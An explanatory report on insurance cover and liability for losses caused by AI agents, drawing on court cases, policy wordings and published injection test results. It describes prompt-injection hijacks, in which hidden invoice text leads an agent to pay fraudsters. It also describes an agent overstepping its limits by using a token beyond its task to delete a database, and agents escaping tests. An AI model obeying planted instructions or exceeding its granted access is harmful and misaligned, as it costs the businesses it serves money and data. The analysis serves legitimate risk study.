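American courts have spent years deciding whether computer fraud cover applies when nobody broke into the system. Universal American, a health insurer, lost about $18 million to false claims for medical services, which healthcare providers submitted through its computer system. Traub Lieberman's *New York Appellate Court Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Coverage* (2013) reports that the system paid claims without manual review. Universal's policy covered a "fraudulent" entry of data into its system.

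New York's highest court decided in 2015 that "fraudulent" described the act of entering the data, so the policy covered hacking but not false information from authorised users. The court also relied on an exclusion for fraudulent documents that someone used to prepare electronic data, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Unambiguous Language in Rider Covered Loss Caused by Hackers Gaining Unauthorized Access*. That exclusion would have made little sense if the policy covered false content.

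Pestmaster Services gave its payroll contractor electronic access to its bank account so that the contractor could collect money and pay Pestmaster's taxes, but the contractor kept some of the money. In *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a computer fraud claim required an unauthorised transfer. Almost every business transaction uses a computer, so a broader reading would have turned the policy into general fraud insurance.

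Pestmaster did not lose completely, because the court sent back the question of two further transfers, worth $11,991.89, which the contractor had allegedly made without authority. The contractor's access to an account therefore did not settle whether every transfer it made was authorised. A company with a hijacked agent could likewise distinguish between the agent's access to an account and its authority to make a particular transfer.

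Later in 2016, the Fifth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company*, where criminals had tricked a company. A caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for a request on letterhead, and the criminals emailed one from a lookalike address. An employee checked the request by calling the number on the letterhead, which belonged to the criminals.

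Apache sent the fraudsters about $7 million. It recovered much of the money and put its remaining loss at about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible. The Fifth Circuit rejected Apache's insurance claim because the email was "merely incidental" to an authorised transfer. The court cited the phone calls, the supervisor's approval and Apache's decision to pay genuine invoices, and said that a better check would have prevented the loss.

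### Companies tricked by email

Two other federal appeals courts ruled for the policyholder in July 2018. In one case, an accounts employee at Medidata, a cloud computing company, had received an emailed request to send $4.8 million to China for an acquisition. The email displayed the name, picture and address of Medidata's president. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Finds Commercial Crime Coverage For $4.8M Email Spoofing Loss* reports that other officers approved the transfer.

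Medidata's policy covered losses from an "entry of Data into" a computer system or a change to its data. The insurer argued that this covered only hacking. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit held that the fraudsters had met the policy's wording by introducing code that made the email system display a false sender. It also held that the employees' part in the transfer did not break the causal link, because they believed they were following a senior colleague's instructions. The court distinguished *Universal American* because computers had played only an incidental part in that fraud. Medidata's award, including interest, was $5,841,787.37.

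A week later, in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), the Sixth Circuit considered the more common wording about using "any computer". Someone impersonating a Chinese supplier had emailed new bank details to American Tooling, a manufacturer in Michigan. The treasurer entered them and a second officer approved the payments, totalling $834,107.76. Travelers argued that the policy applied only if a criminal gained access to the company's computer or controlled it. The court replied that Travelers could have written that limit into the policy but had not.

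Travelers also argued that the loss was indirect, because American Tooling owed its real supplier the money anyway. The court compared the loss to a thief snatching a five-dollar bill as its owner is about to repay a friend. American Tooling lost its money when it made the transfer, and the false emails had induced every step that led to the transfer.

The Sixth Circuit contrasted this with a case the Eleventh Circuit had decided two months earlier. Fraudsters exploited a flaw to redeem prepaid debit cards twice, and the company, Interactive Communications, moved money into an account to cover the cards. The company could still freeze the money until the fraudsters spent it and another firm deducted the purchases, so the loss did not result directly from the computer fraud. On that reasoning, a hijacked agent's payment is a more direct loss if the company loses control of the money at once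 than if the money goes into an account the company can freeze.

In *Can Human Error Really Constitute Insured Computer Fraud* (2018), Foggan and Corrao predicted that the split between the courts would lead to more litigation. The most important later decision is the Ninth Circuit's 2022 ruling in *Ernst and Haas Management Company, Inc. v. Hiscox, Inc*. A clerk at a property management company paid $50,000 and then $150,000 after receiving emails that seemed to come from her boss. When a third email asked for $470,000, she checked with him and discovered the fraud. The insurer, Hiscox, refused to pay because an employee had started the transfers.

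The lower court had agreed with Hiscox, relying on *Pestmaster*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, limiting *Pestmaster* to theft by someone the company had authorised to handle the money. It rejected the idea that a fraud becomes authorised "precisely when it succeeded". The court allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not order Hiscox to pay. It considered only the company's 2012 policy, although Hiscox had relied on a later version that the company believed offered less cover.

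*American Tooling* and *Ernst* favour policyholders and are now the stronger authorities on the usual computer fraud wording. *Pestmaster*, *Apache* and *Medidata* carry less weight because the courts did not issue them as binding precedents. But federal courts apply state contract law in these disputes, so an insurer in Texas could still find *Apache* useful. Insurers can also change the wording when they renew a policy.

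### Exclusions for people the company trusted

Even if a loss meets the policy's trigger, the insurer can use an exclusion to deny the claim. Some policies exclude money that the company handed over voluntarily. Travelers' policy with American Tooling excluded losses from "giving or surrendering" money in an exchange or purchase, even a fraudulent one. The Sixth Circuit refused to apply the exclusion because American Tooling had paid the impersonator without getting anything in exchange. The exclusion would be more likely to defeat a claim from a company whose hijacked agent bought goods from a fake shop.

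Other exclusions apply to property that the company entrusted to someone else. In *Southern California Counseling Center v. Great American Insurance Co* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that an exclusion for losses caused by "authorized representatives" barred a claim over a payroll service. According to Troutman's *Exclusion for Losses Caused by Authorized Representatives Was Not Ambiguous*, the court used a dictionary definition of a representative as someone who stands for or acts on behalf of another.

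An insurer could try to apply that definition to the provider of a bill-paying agent. The company would answer that the provider only supplied software. That answer would be weaker under PLF's social engineering cover, which excludes transfers involving a third party that "had authorized access to the Covered Party’s authentication mechanism". A provider that holds the company's bank token may well fit that description.

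A third exclusion could have the opposite effect. In *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in April 2018, employees of a seafood company had changed a supplier's bank details after receiving false emails. The company lost $713,890, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rules Travelers Case Involving Social Engineering Fraud and Cyber*. Travelers did not have to pay because the policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person having the authority to enter" the company's computer system.

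Three months later, the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the same exclusion in *American Tooling*. The policy's definition of electronic data left out instructions to a computer, and the court treated the payment details as instructions.

An AI agent is not a natural person, so if one had entered the false bank details, Aqua Star could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. Travelers might have replied that the loss resulted "indirectly" from an employee who set up the agent, but that would have been a harder argument. It would be odd for a company to have better cover for a deceived agent than for a deceived clerk, and insurers could easily remove the difference by deleting "natural".

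### Why a hijack could go either way

None of these decisions involves an AI agent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares types of AI risk with insurers' public materials. It treats prompt injection under ordinary cyber policies as a grey area, citing the question of whether it counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" as an example.

Suppose a small company uses the bill-paying agent from the earlier example, with every amount ten times larger because a loss of $1,800 might fall below the deductible. The invoice with hidden text in case B then costs the company $18,000.

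The company can argue that a stranger used a computer to send the text that caused the payment, and that no employee approved it. Hidden instructions interfere with software more directly than the false sender's name did in *Medidata*. Causation is also simpler than in *Apache*, where several people reviewed the request between the email and the payment. The agent could go from reading the invoice to paying it in seconds.

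The insurer would first point out that the company had authorised the agent to pay bills, that the agent used a genuine token, and that the bank carried out its instruction. On this view, the agent resembles the payroll contractor in *Pestmaster*, and the invoice resembles the false medical claims in *Universal American*, which an automated system accepted and paid.

The company has the better argument under the usual computer fraud wording, at least where courts follow *American Tooling* or *Ernst*. *Pestmaster* is different because the payroll contractor there stole money it had been trusted to handle, while the bill-paying agent followed a fraudster's instruction. The company's position would be weaker under wording like Universal American's, especially if the invoice had no hidden text and demanded payment for work nobody had done. Such an invoice would be false content in an otherwise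 normal transaction.

Bennett Jones' *Cyber Security Loss due to Social Engineering Attack Covered Under Insurance Policy* describes two 2017 cases in which courts refused funds transfer fraud cover because the victims knew of the instructions to their banks or had consented to them. In case B, nobody at the company knew about the payment in advance. However, the cover usually requires someone else to have sent the instruction to the bank, and the company's own agent sent this one. This resembles the dispute under Regulation E about who initiated the transfer.

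Hiscox's 2012 policy also covered a false instruction that the company itself received, but only if it appeared to come from an employee. The policy might therefore cover hidden text posing as a note from the finance director, but it would not cover an ordinary supplier's invoice.

PLF's social engineering cover fits a hijack badly, although this type of cover seems the natural one for a trick. It requires the policyholder to have relied on the false statement, and only the agent read it. The company would also have to show that someone had verified the request through another channel. Even if it met both conditions, the policy could exclude the claim because the provider had access to the token.

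The company also needs evidence. In *American Tooling*, Michigan law required the policyholder to prove that its loss was covered, and the insurer to prove that any exclusion applied. The bank's record would not show a hijack, so the company would need to keep the invoice and the agent's log.

### Cases A to D as company losses

The table applies the two lines of decisions to the company's claims. The narrow reading follows *Pestmaster* and *Apache*, and the broad reading follows *American Tooling* and *Ernst*.

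| Case | Computer fraud, narrow reading | Computer fraud, broad reading | Funds transfer fraud | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen token | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| B: fraudulent invoice | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| C: misread water bill | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D: payment from savings | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

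Most people would expect a policy against unauthorised access to cover case A, but some wording could defeat the claim. Universal American's policy covered only entries into the insured's "proprietary Computer System", whereas the thief in case A took the token from the provider's computers and used it at the bank. PLF's funds transfer cover excludes losses from the theft of confidential information, "including a PIN or security code", and a token could count as confidential information. It also excludes losses from fraudulent instructions. Taken literally, that exclusion would remove the cover the clause is supposed to provide, so a court would probably look for a narrower meaning.

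Neither case C nor case D involved a fraudster, so neither can be a crime claim. PLF's social engineering cover also excludes "accounting or arithmetical errors". If an accountant's agent made either mistake with a client's money, the client could claim compensation from the accountant, whose professional liability insurance might pay.

### A deletion with no attacker

The PocketOS deletion resembles the usual triggers even less, because nobody stole anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays* (2026) concludes that there was "no attacker anywhere and possibly no trigger". Crime cover would help little, since it pays for losses of money, securities and usually tangible property.

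Under a cyber policy with PLF's wording, a company in PocketOS's position could argue that the agent used a computer "in an unauthorized manner", since the token was meant only for managing web domains. The insurer would reply that there was no security failure, because the token allowed the deletion. A policy that also covered authorised systems acting against their owner's instructions would avoid this dispute. Some insurers have begun to sell cover written for AI.

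Another obstacle is that PLF pays to restore data only on computers that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases. Railway ran the servers that held PocketOS's database, so PocketOS would have to argue that renting space on them met this condition. Cover for lost income has the same restriction and starts only after a 12-hour wait.

The company would have a better chance of being covered if its customers sued. PLF's liability cover applies to a "Data Breach", which the policy defines to include the loss of other people's confidential information in the policyholder's care. The definition does not require an intruder or a failure of security, so the policy could cover car-rental firms' claims over missing bookings. The insurer might dispute whether a few days without access counted as a loss, since Railway eventually recovered the data.

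Software companies can also buy technology errors and omissions cover, a form of professional liability insurance. If the rental firms claimed that the company had carelessly left a powerful token where an agent could find it, this cover might pay their compensation. It would not normally pay for the company's own lost income or the cost of rebuilding its database.

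## Insurance written with AI agents in mind

Few of the policies in these disputes mention AI. Insurers have begun to change that by attaching amendments, called endorsements, to policies. Some endorsements exclude losses involving AI, and others confirm that they are covered. Insurers made a similar change after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, when they realised that policies written for other risks might cover computer attacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then required property policies to include explicit wording on such attacks, as Leung and colleagues recount.

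### Exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business has to compensate someone for an injury, damaged property or a wrong such as defamation. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the text:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI.
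- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy on products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model fits this definition even when its task is to pay bills.

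Even without the exclusions, general liability insurance would not have paid in any of the four bill-paying cases, because it covers injury and property damage, not lost money. ISO's standard policy does not treat electronic data as property, so it would not normally cover a deleted database. The exclusions would matter if an agent that ran a building's heating turned it off in January and a pipe burst and flooded a tenant's unit. The insurer could refuse the claim whether the agent had followed a stranger's hidden text (a hijack), misread the thermostat (a misdirection) or used a heating login it found while booking a cleaner (an overreach).

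It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers file to use them, but an executive at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many had adopted them. No leading court decision has interpreted them yet.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced a much broader exclusion in 2025 for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance. The exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints in full, removes cover for claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. If a bookkeeping firm's agent sent a client's money to the wrong place, the firm would have no cover for the client's claim, whether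 the cause was a hijack, a misdirection or an overreach.

The word "anyone" means the exclusion does not require the policyholder to have used AI. It expressly includes a failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. If a fraudster writes a fake invoice with a chatbot and the policyholder's human bookkeeper pays it, Berkley could refuse the claim even if the policyholder had never used an AI product. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a different exclusion that is limited to generative AI used "by the insured", which would leave the bookkeeper's mistake covered.

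Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. That might include an ordinary spam filter. Other insurers' definitions are no easier to apply. Reuters (2025) found that Cincinnati Financial started with a broad definition but added a phrase that seemed to limit it to generative AI, and that Frederick Mutual used a circular definition, describing AI as anything that uses AI.

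### Sublimits and confirmed cover

Some insurers have capped particular AI losses instead of excluding them. According to Life Insurance International, which summarised a *Financial Times* report, QBE introduced a sublimit for "LLM jacking", in which criminals break into a language model that a company pays for and use it themselves. That is a breach rather than a delegation failure, but the insurance broker Assured (2026) lists one other early example, a sublimit for regulatory fines linked to misuse of AI. Any kind of delegation failure that exposed personal data could lead to a fine. Neither sublimit would reduce the payout for money that a hijacked agent sent to a fraudster.

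The cyber insurer Coalition took the opposite approach in an endorsement it announced in 2024 (Coalition, 2024). The endorsement added an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of a computer system's security, to the events that trigger the policy. It also extended funds transfer fraud cover to fraudulent instructions transmitted through deepfakes "or any other artificial intelligence technology".

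The first change helps with hijacks that steal data. A table in Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists the use of prompt injection to extract customer data as a covered security failure. Coverage for hijacked payments is less certain. All of the table's examples of funds transfer fraud involve a deceived employee, but an insured company could argue that its agent was the AI technology through which the fraudster's instruction reached the bank. This is a stronger argument than the older wording allowed. In its guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb still tells buyers to check whether AI output counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy.

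Misdirection fits neither change, since it involves no fraud and usually no failure of security. It is unclear whether Coalition covers overreach. Its blog post *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) gives an agent accidentally deleting a database as its example of AI causing a loss by itself, and promises cover for the consequences. But the post is not a contract, and a company in PocketOS's position would still have to show that the deletion met the policy's definition of a security failure.

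Beazley, a London insurer, made two announcements in September 2026. The first was a "clarifying endorsement", which covers AI-related events within existing cover, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, notes that it deals with attackers' use of AI but leaves questions about the client's own use. Whether a hijacked payment is covered would therefore still depend on the older policy wording.

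A week later, Beazley added endorsements for the client's own AI. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) reports that one covers allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and another covers income lost when a company has to shut down an AI system because of performance problems. If a company switched off its bill-paying agent after finding that it had misread a bill, the second endorsement might cover the income lost during the shutdown but not the mistaken payment.

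Insurers were reviewing their definitions before these announcements. Rooprai and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters in August, in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were adapting their wording. The insurers were considering, among other questions, whether an autonomous AI system could count as an attacker. They were responding to a series of incidents in which developers' agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies.

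Those incidents differ from most delegation failures, in which the agent harms the person or company it works for. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurance company Armilla, who said the harder cases had "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorised credential use". His description fits misdirection and overreach well, although Armilla has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps in ordinary policies. If insurers decided that an AI system can be an attacker, a company could argue that its own agent became one when it used a login it was never meant to use.

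### Specialist cover

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues describe the best-known products from public materials:

| Product | What it pays for | What it requires or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI liability | Others' claims over model errors and agent failures | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC AI liability | Others' claims over an agent's false output, infringement of intellectual property or data leaks | An audit against the AIUC-1 standard; up to $50 million |
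| Munich Re's aiSure | Payments a company owes under a guarantee of its AI's performance | Regular reporting and a limit for each guarantee |

Armilla and AIUC sell liability policies, which suit the provider of an agent or a bookkeeping firm that uses one for clients. A small company that lost its own money to a fraudulent invoice might benefit indirectly if it sued the provider and the provider had such a policy.

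Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures AI providers' performance guarantees. For example, a provider might guarantee that its agent misreads no more than one bill in 1,000. If the agent did worse, the provider would compensate its customers and Munich Re would cover the cost. This kind of insurance suits misdirection, because people can measure an error rate in advance. But one disastrous error would not trigger the guarantee if the overall rate stayed within the limit, and overreach is difficult to measure this way.

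Hiscox offers something closer to ordinary professional insurance. Reuters (2025) reports that Hiscox's British policy for technology firms covers errors that occur when AI used to complete a contract goes wrong, or when someone enters the wrong information into an AI tool. That would cover many cases in which a misdirected agent harms a client.

Insurers may also ask about permissions before they sell a policy. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests questions such as who is accountable for each autonomous system, what stops it from reaching data outside its scope, and whether written rules forbid particular actions. The answers would show insurers a risk of overreach before any loss occurred.

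### Two papers that map the market

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, making 1,430 pairs. Three people independently coded each pair from public materials, then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code.

| Position on the threat | Pairs | Share of the 461 pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|
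| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear under existing wording | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The high share of affirmative cover partly reflects the method. The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, without seeing the contract, and the paper calls its figure an upper bound. The sample also contained 14 products offering AI cover and only 6 exclusions or expected exclusions, so the high share does not contradict the law firm Fenwick's finding that insurers more commonly use exclusions. One exclusion in a standard form could affect more businesses than several specialist products.

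The coders found that AIUC claimed to cover 44 threats, Coalition's AI endorsement 41, Armilla 30 and aiSure 12. They recorded Berkley's exclusion as removing cover for 39 threats and the ISO exclusions for only 3, but warned that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. The threats specific to agents come mainly from OWASP's lists, which have no category that clearly fits the misread water bill. The closest is hallucination, which eight products claim to cover.

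A companion paper matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products affirmatively covered it. Seven covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, though no incidents matched it. Drift incidents may be undercounted, since gradual decline rarely makes the news.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, ranks AI systems by how much they can do without a person, from chatbots that only draft text, through agents that carry out transactions, to systems that control physical equipment. Zhu argues that this authority should be a main factor in the premium, because the same model is far riskier in a payment system than in a drafting tool. Pricing this way would reward a company for limiting what its agent's token allows, while a price based only on the model's accuracy would not. Zhu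 also expects several kinds of policy to share AI losses under explicit rules. These rules would help with events like the Drift thefts, which Leung and colleagues note could be a cyber event, an agent failure and an excluded general liability event at once.

### Why the cover is hard to price

An insurer normally estimates the cost of future claims from past ones. Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re does not publish aiSure's losses. A short record without claims is weak evidence of safety. If 300 firms each had an independent 1% chance of a loss in a year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them had one:

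0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record also goes out of date quickly, because a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, which may reduce one kind of error and introduce another. Zhu points out that cyber insurers faced a similar shortage of data and relied on scenarios, exposure estimates and help from reinsurers, who insure other insurers.

Accumulation, the build-up of many losses from one cause, is a harder problem. A fraudster could send the same poisoned invoice to thousands of firms, and every firm whose agent ran on a vulnerable model might pay it. Even without an attacker, a model update that made an agent misplace decimal points could cause its customers to all start overpaying on the same day.

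Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $18,000 to a hijack in a year. The expected loss is $180 a firm, or $180,000 in total. If the losses are independent, about ten firms will claim in a typical year. With *n* firms, a probability *p* and a loss *L*, the standard deviation of the total is:

L × √(n × p × (1 − p)) = $18,000 × √9.9 ≈ $57,000

Now suppose that all the losses have the same cause. There is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw hits every firm, and otherwise nobody loses anything. Each firm's expected loss is still $180, but the standard deviation becomes:

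n × L × √(p × (1 − p)) ≈ $1.79 million

A more realistic portfolio would have both independent and shared losses. In the middle row of the table, each firm has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss, and there is a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw hits 100 of the firms. The last column shows how much money the insurer needs in order to pay every claim in at least 99.5% of years.

| Cause of the losses | Expected total | Standard deviation | Money needed |
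|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $180,000 | $57,000 | $342,000 |
| One-tenth from a shared flaw | $180,000 | $187,000 | $1.96 million |
| All from a shared flaw | $180,000 | $1.79 million | $18 million |

If the insurer charged each firm $250, it would collect $250,000 a year. That leaves a reasonable margin for independent losses, but one flaw that hit every firm would cost 72 years of premiums. Selling more policies makes independent losses more predictable relative to the total, but it does not help with a shared flaw if the new customers use the same model.

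Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this accumulated risk across insurers' customers. They consider remedies including firms using more than one model provider, pools that share losses between insurers, bonds that lose value after a defined disaster, and a government guarantee. These bonds need a measurable trigger, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and model failures have no equivalent. Insurers may first cap or exclude losses from a failure at a single model provider, which would leave their customers without cover for the worst events.

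### Wording based on instructions and limits

A policy could avoid the argument over "unauthorised access" by making cover depend on whose instruction the agent followed and what limits the policyholder had set. The trigger might read:

> The insurer will pay for lost money and the cost of restoring data if an AI agent uses a credential that the policyholder gave it or left within its reach, and the agent (a) follows an instruction from someone the policyholder had not allowed to instruct it, (b) exceeds a written limit that the policyholder set before the loss, or (c) misreads a genuine instruction or the facts it needs to carry it out.

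Part (a) covers hijack, part (b) overreach and part (c) misdirection. An insurer could set a separate price and limit for each. In case B, the company would not have to prove that the fraudster entered a computer system or sent the order to the bank. PocketOS might have a claim under (b), since its founder says the project's settings forbade destructive commands the user had not requested. Losses caused by a thief using a stolen token would still come under ordinary cyber or crime cover.

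Insurers and policyholders would probably disagree about what counts as an instruction. Hidden text that tells the agent to pay is clearly one. An invoice for plumbing work that never happened is a false statement of fact, so it might belong under (c). If (c) had a much lower limit, the two sides would repeat the old dispute over whether a loss was computer fraud or social engineering. Part (a) would also be hard to apply to a customer-service agent like Meta's, because the company wants strangers to instruct it. The policy would need to distinguish permission to ask for help from permission to change someone else's account.

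Relying on written limits could encourage a company to forbid its agent to do almost anything risky and enforce none of those rules, because that would give it the widest cover under (b). To prevent this, the insurer could require the company to build a limit into the token wherever the bank or website allowed it. Part (b) would then pay mainly when a limit could not be enforced that way, such as a rule about the purpose of an email. In case D, a company that never wrote down that savings were off limits would have no claim under (b), however obvious the limit seemed to its staff.

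A company may also struggle to get evidence for its claim, because the provider may hold the records and have its own reasons not to release them. The company could then pay for cover it has no way to claim on. To avoid this, a policy could require the company to choose a provider that keeps a usable log and shares it after a loss.

The parties could also disagree about how many events occurred. Suppose a policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit for each event, and one poisoned document leads an agent to make ten payments of $18,000. If the payments count as one event, the insurer pays $100,000. If they count as ten, the company bears ten deductibles and the insurer pays $130,000.

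## Dividing the loss among user, agent provider and platform

An insurer that pays for a hijack can usually take over its customer's claim and sue whoever was responsible, so insurance does not determine who should finally bear the loss. A common principle in legal theory places the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider".

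Suppose one user in 1,000 loses $1,800 to a hijacked agent each year, an average of $1.80 per user. The agent's provider could prevent these losses for $1.20 per user by making the agent ask before it pays anyone new. If the provider has to cover the losses, it will add this check, because $1.20 is less than $1.80. If users have to cover them, the provider saves money by leaving the check out, unless customers can tell safe agents from unsafe ones. Users could read every invoice themselves, but that would take time worth more than $1.80 and remove most of the reason for using an agent.

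These figures are invented. Applying the principle to real agents requires evidence of what each party can actually prevent.

### How often prompt injection succeeds in tests

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its Claude models from tests in which an agent works on an ordinary task while the tester plants instructions in material the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

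| Claude model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
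| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures in the first row come from VentureBeat, which took them from the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks that Anthropic released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the later results. The security firm Gray Swan designed the general test, though Anthropic published the comparison.

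The number of attempts matters because a fraudster can try again at almost no cost. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach a 79% chance of at least one success. Reaching 79% took 200 attempts, which suggests that almost every attempt failed in some scenarios while others needed only a few. A fraudster would look for the more vulnerable scenarios and could practise on a private copy of the agent first.

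Safeguards cut successful browser attacks on Opus 4.5 by more than four-fifths, but in another setting they cut the success rate against Opus 4.6 by only about a quarter after 200 attempts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on the share of all attacks that succeeded and the second on the chance that at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

The Decoder's headline is too optimistic about Opus 5. No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/129)). Gray Swan's test also found some attacks that worked. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 1 September, so these rates may soon be out of date.

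Newer models are not always harder to hijack. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's test, but its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests were between those of two earlier models. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, concluded in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the system card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

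Some weaknesses lie outside the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that compromised AI agents within about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email, because the software did not check that the request came from the user. This flaw would have remained even if the model had resisted every prompt injection, and only the provider could repair it.

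*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents. The report is evidence of preparation rather than losses, but losses have occurred too. In one case, a hijacked trading agent sent away cryptocurrency.

An attack's success rate in a prompt injection test does not measure a user's chance of losing money. For the user to lose money in case B, the invoice must also reach an agent that can pay, and the bank must let the payment through. The tests also do not measure how often an agent pays a false invoice that contains no hidden text.

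On this evidence, the provider can usually prevent a hijack at the lowest cost. Only the provider can train the model and add safeguards around it, while the user cannot see the hidden text. But some attacks still succeed against very good models, so it is worth having a second barrier that works after the model has been hijacked. The provider can require confirmation for new recipients, and the bank can delay unusual payments.

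### Suing the provider for negligence

A user who sues the provider for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, an American court expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. In the example above, $1.20 is less than 0.001 × $1,800, so a provider that left out the confirmation would be careless.

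The harm must also be foreseeable. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make with a new input, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose. One answer, which Yao takes from the legal scholar Lior, is to ask whether this class of failure was foreseeable. Providers would struggle to deny that hijacks were foreseeable, since some publish the success rates. Yao accepts that this approach helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

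Yao proposes using the log of the interaction to find the point at which the agent left the task its user had authorised. Developers would have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires an agent to check its user's constraints, disclose what it does not know, confirm important steps and keep records. In case D, a court would ask whether the agent had ever shown the user a plan that involved the savings account. This is a good question for allocating loss, but the approach assumes that the log exists and that the user can obtain it.

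In the United States, the type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. In negligence cases, courts generally do not award compensation for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. A gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015 and 2016, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

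One reason for the rule is that financial harm can spread without limit, from a closed street to its shops and then to their suppliers. That concern hardly applies to case B, where the loss is one user's $1,800. But courts also use the rule to confine contracting parties to claims under their contract, and the user has a contract with the provider. The rule has exceptions for some professionals, such as accountants, and for careless false statements. A provider that wrongly told users its agent always asks before paying a new recipient would therefore be in a weaker position than one that made no such claim.

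### What the provider's terms leave

The user may recover little under the contract. Software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and cap their liability, often at an amount based on recent fees. If the cap were a year's fees, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 and would still bear $1,560 of the loss in case B. American courts often enforce such caps for ordinary carelessness, though not for fraud or deliberate harm. European consumer law makes it easier for users to challenge the caps as unfair.

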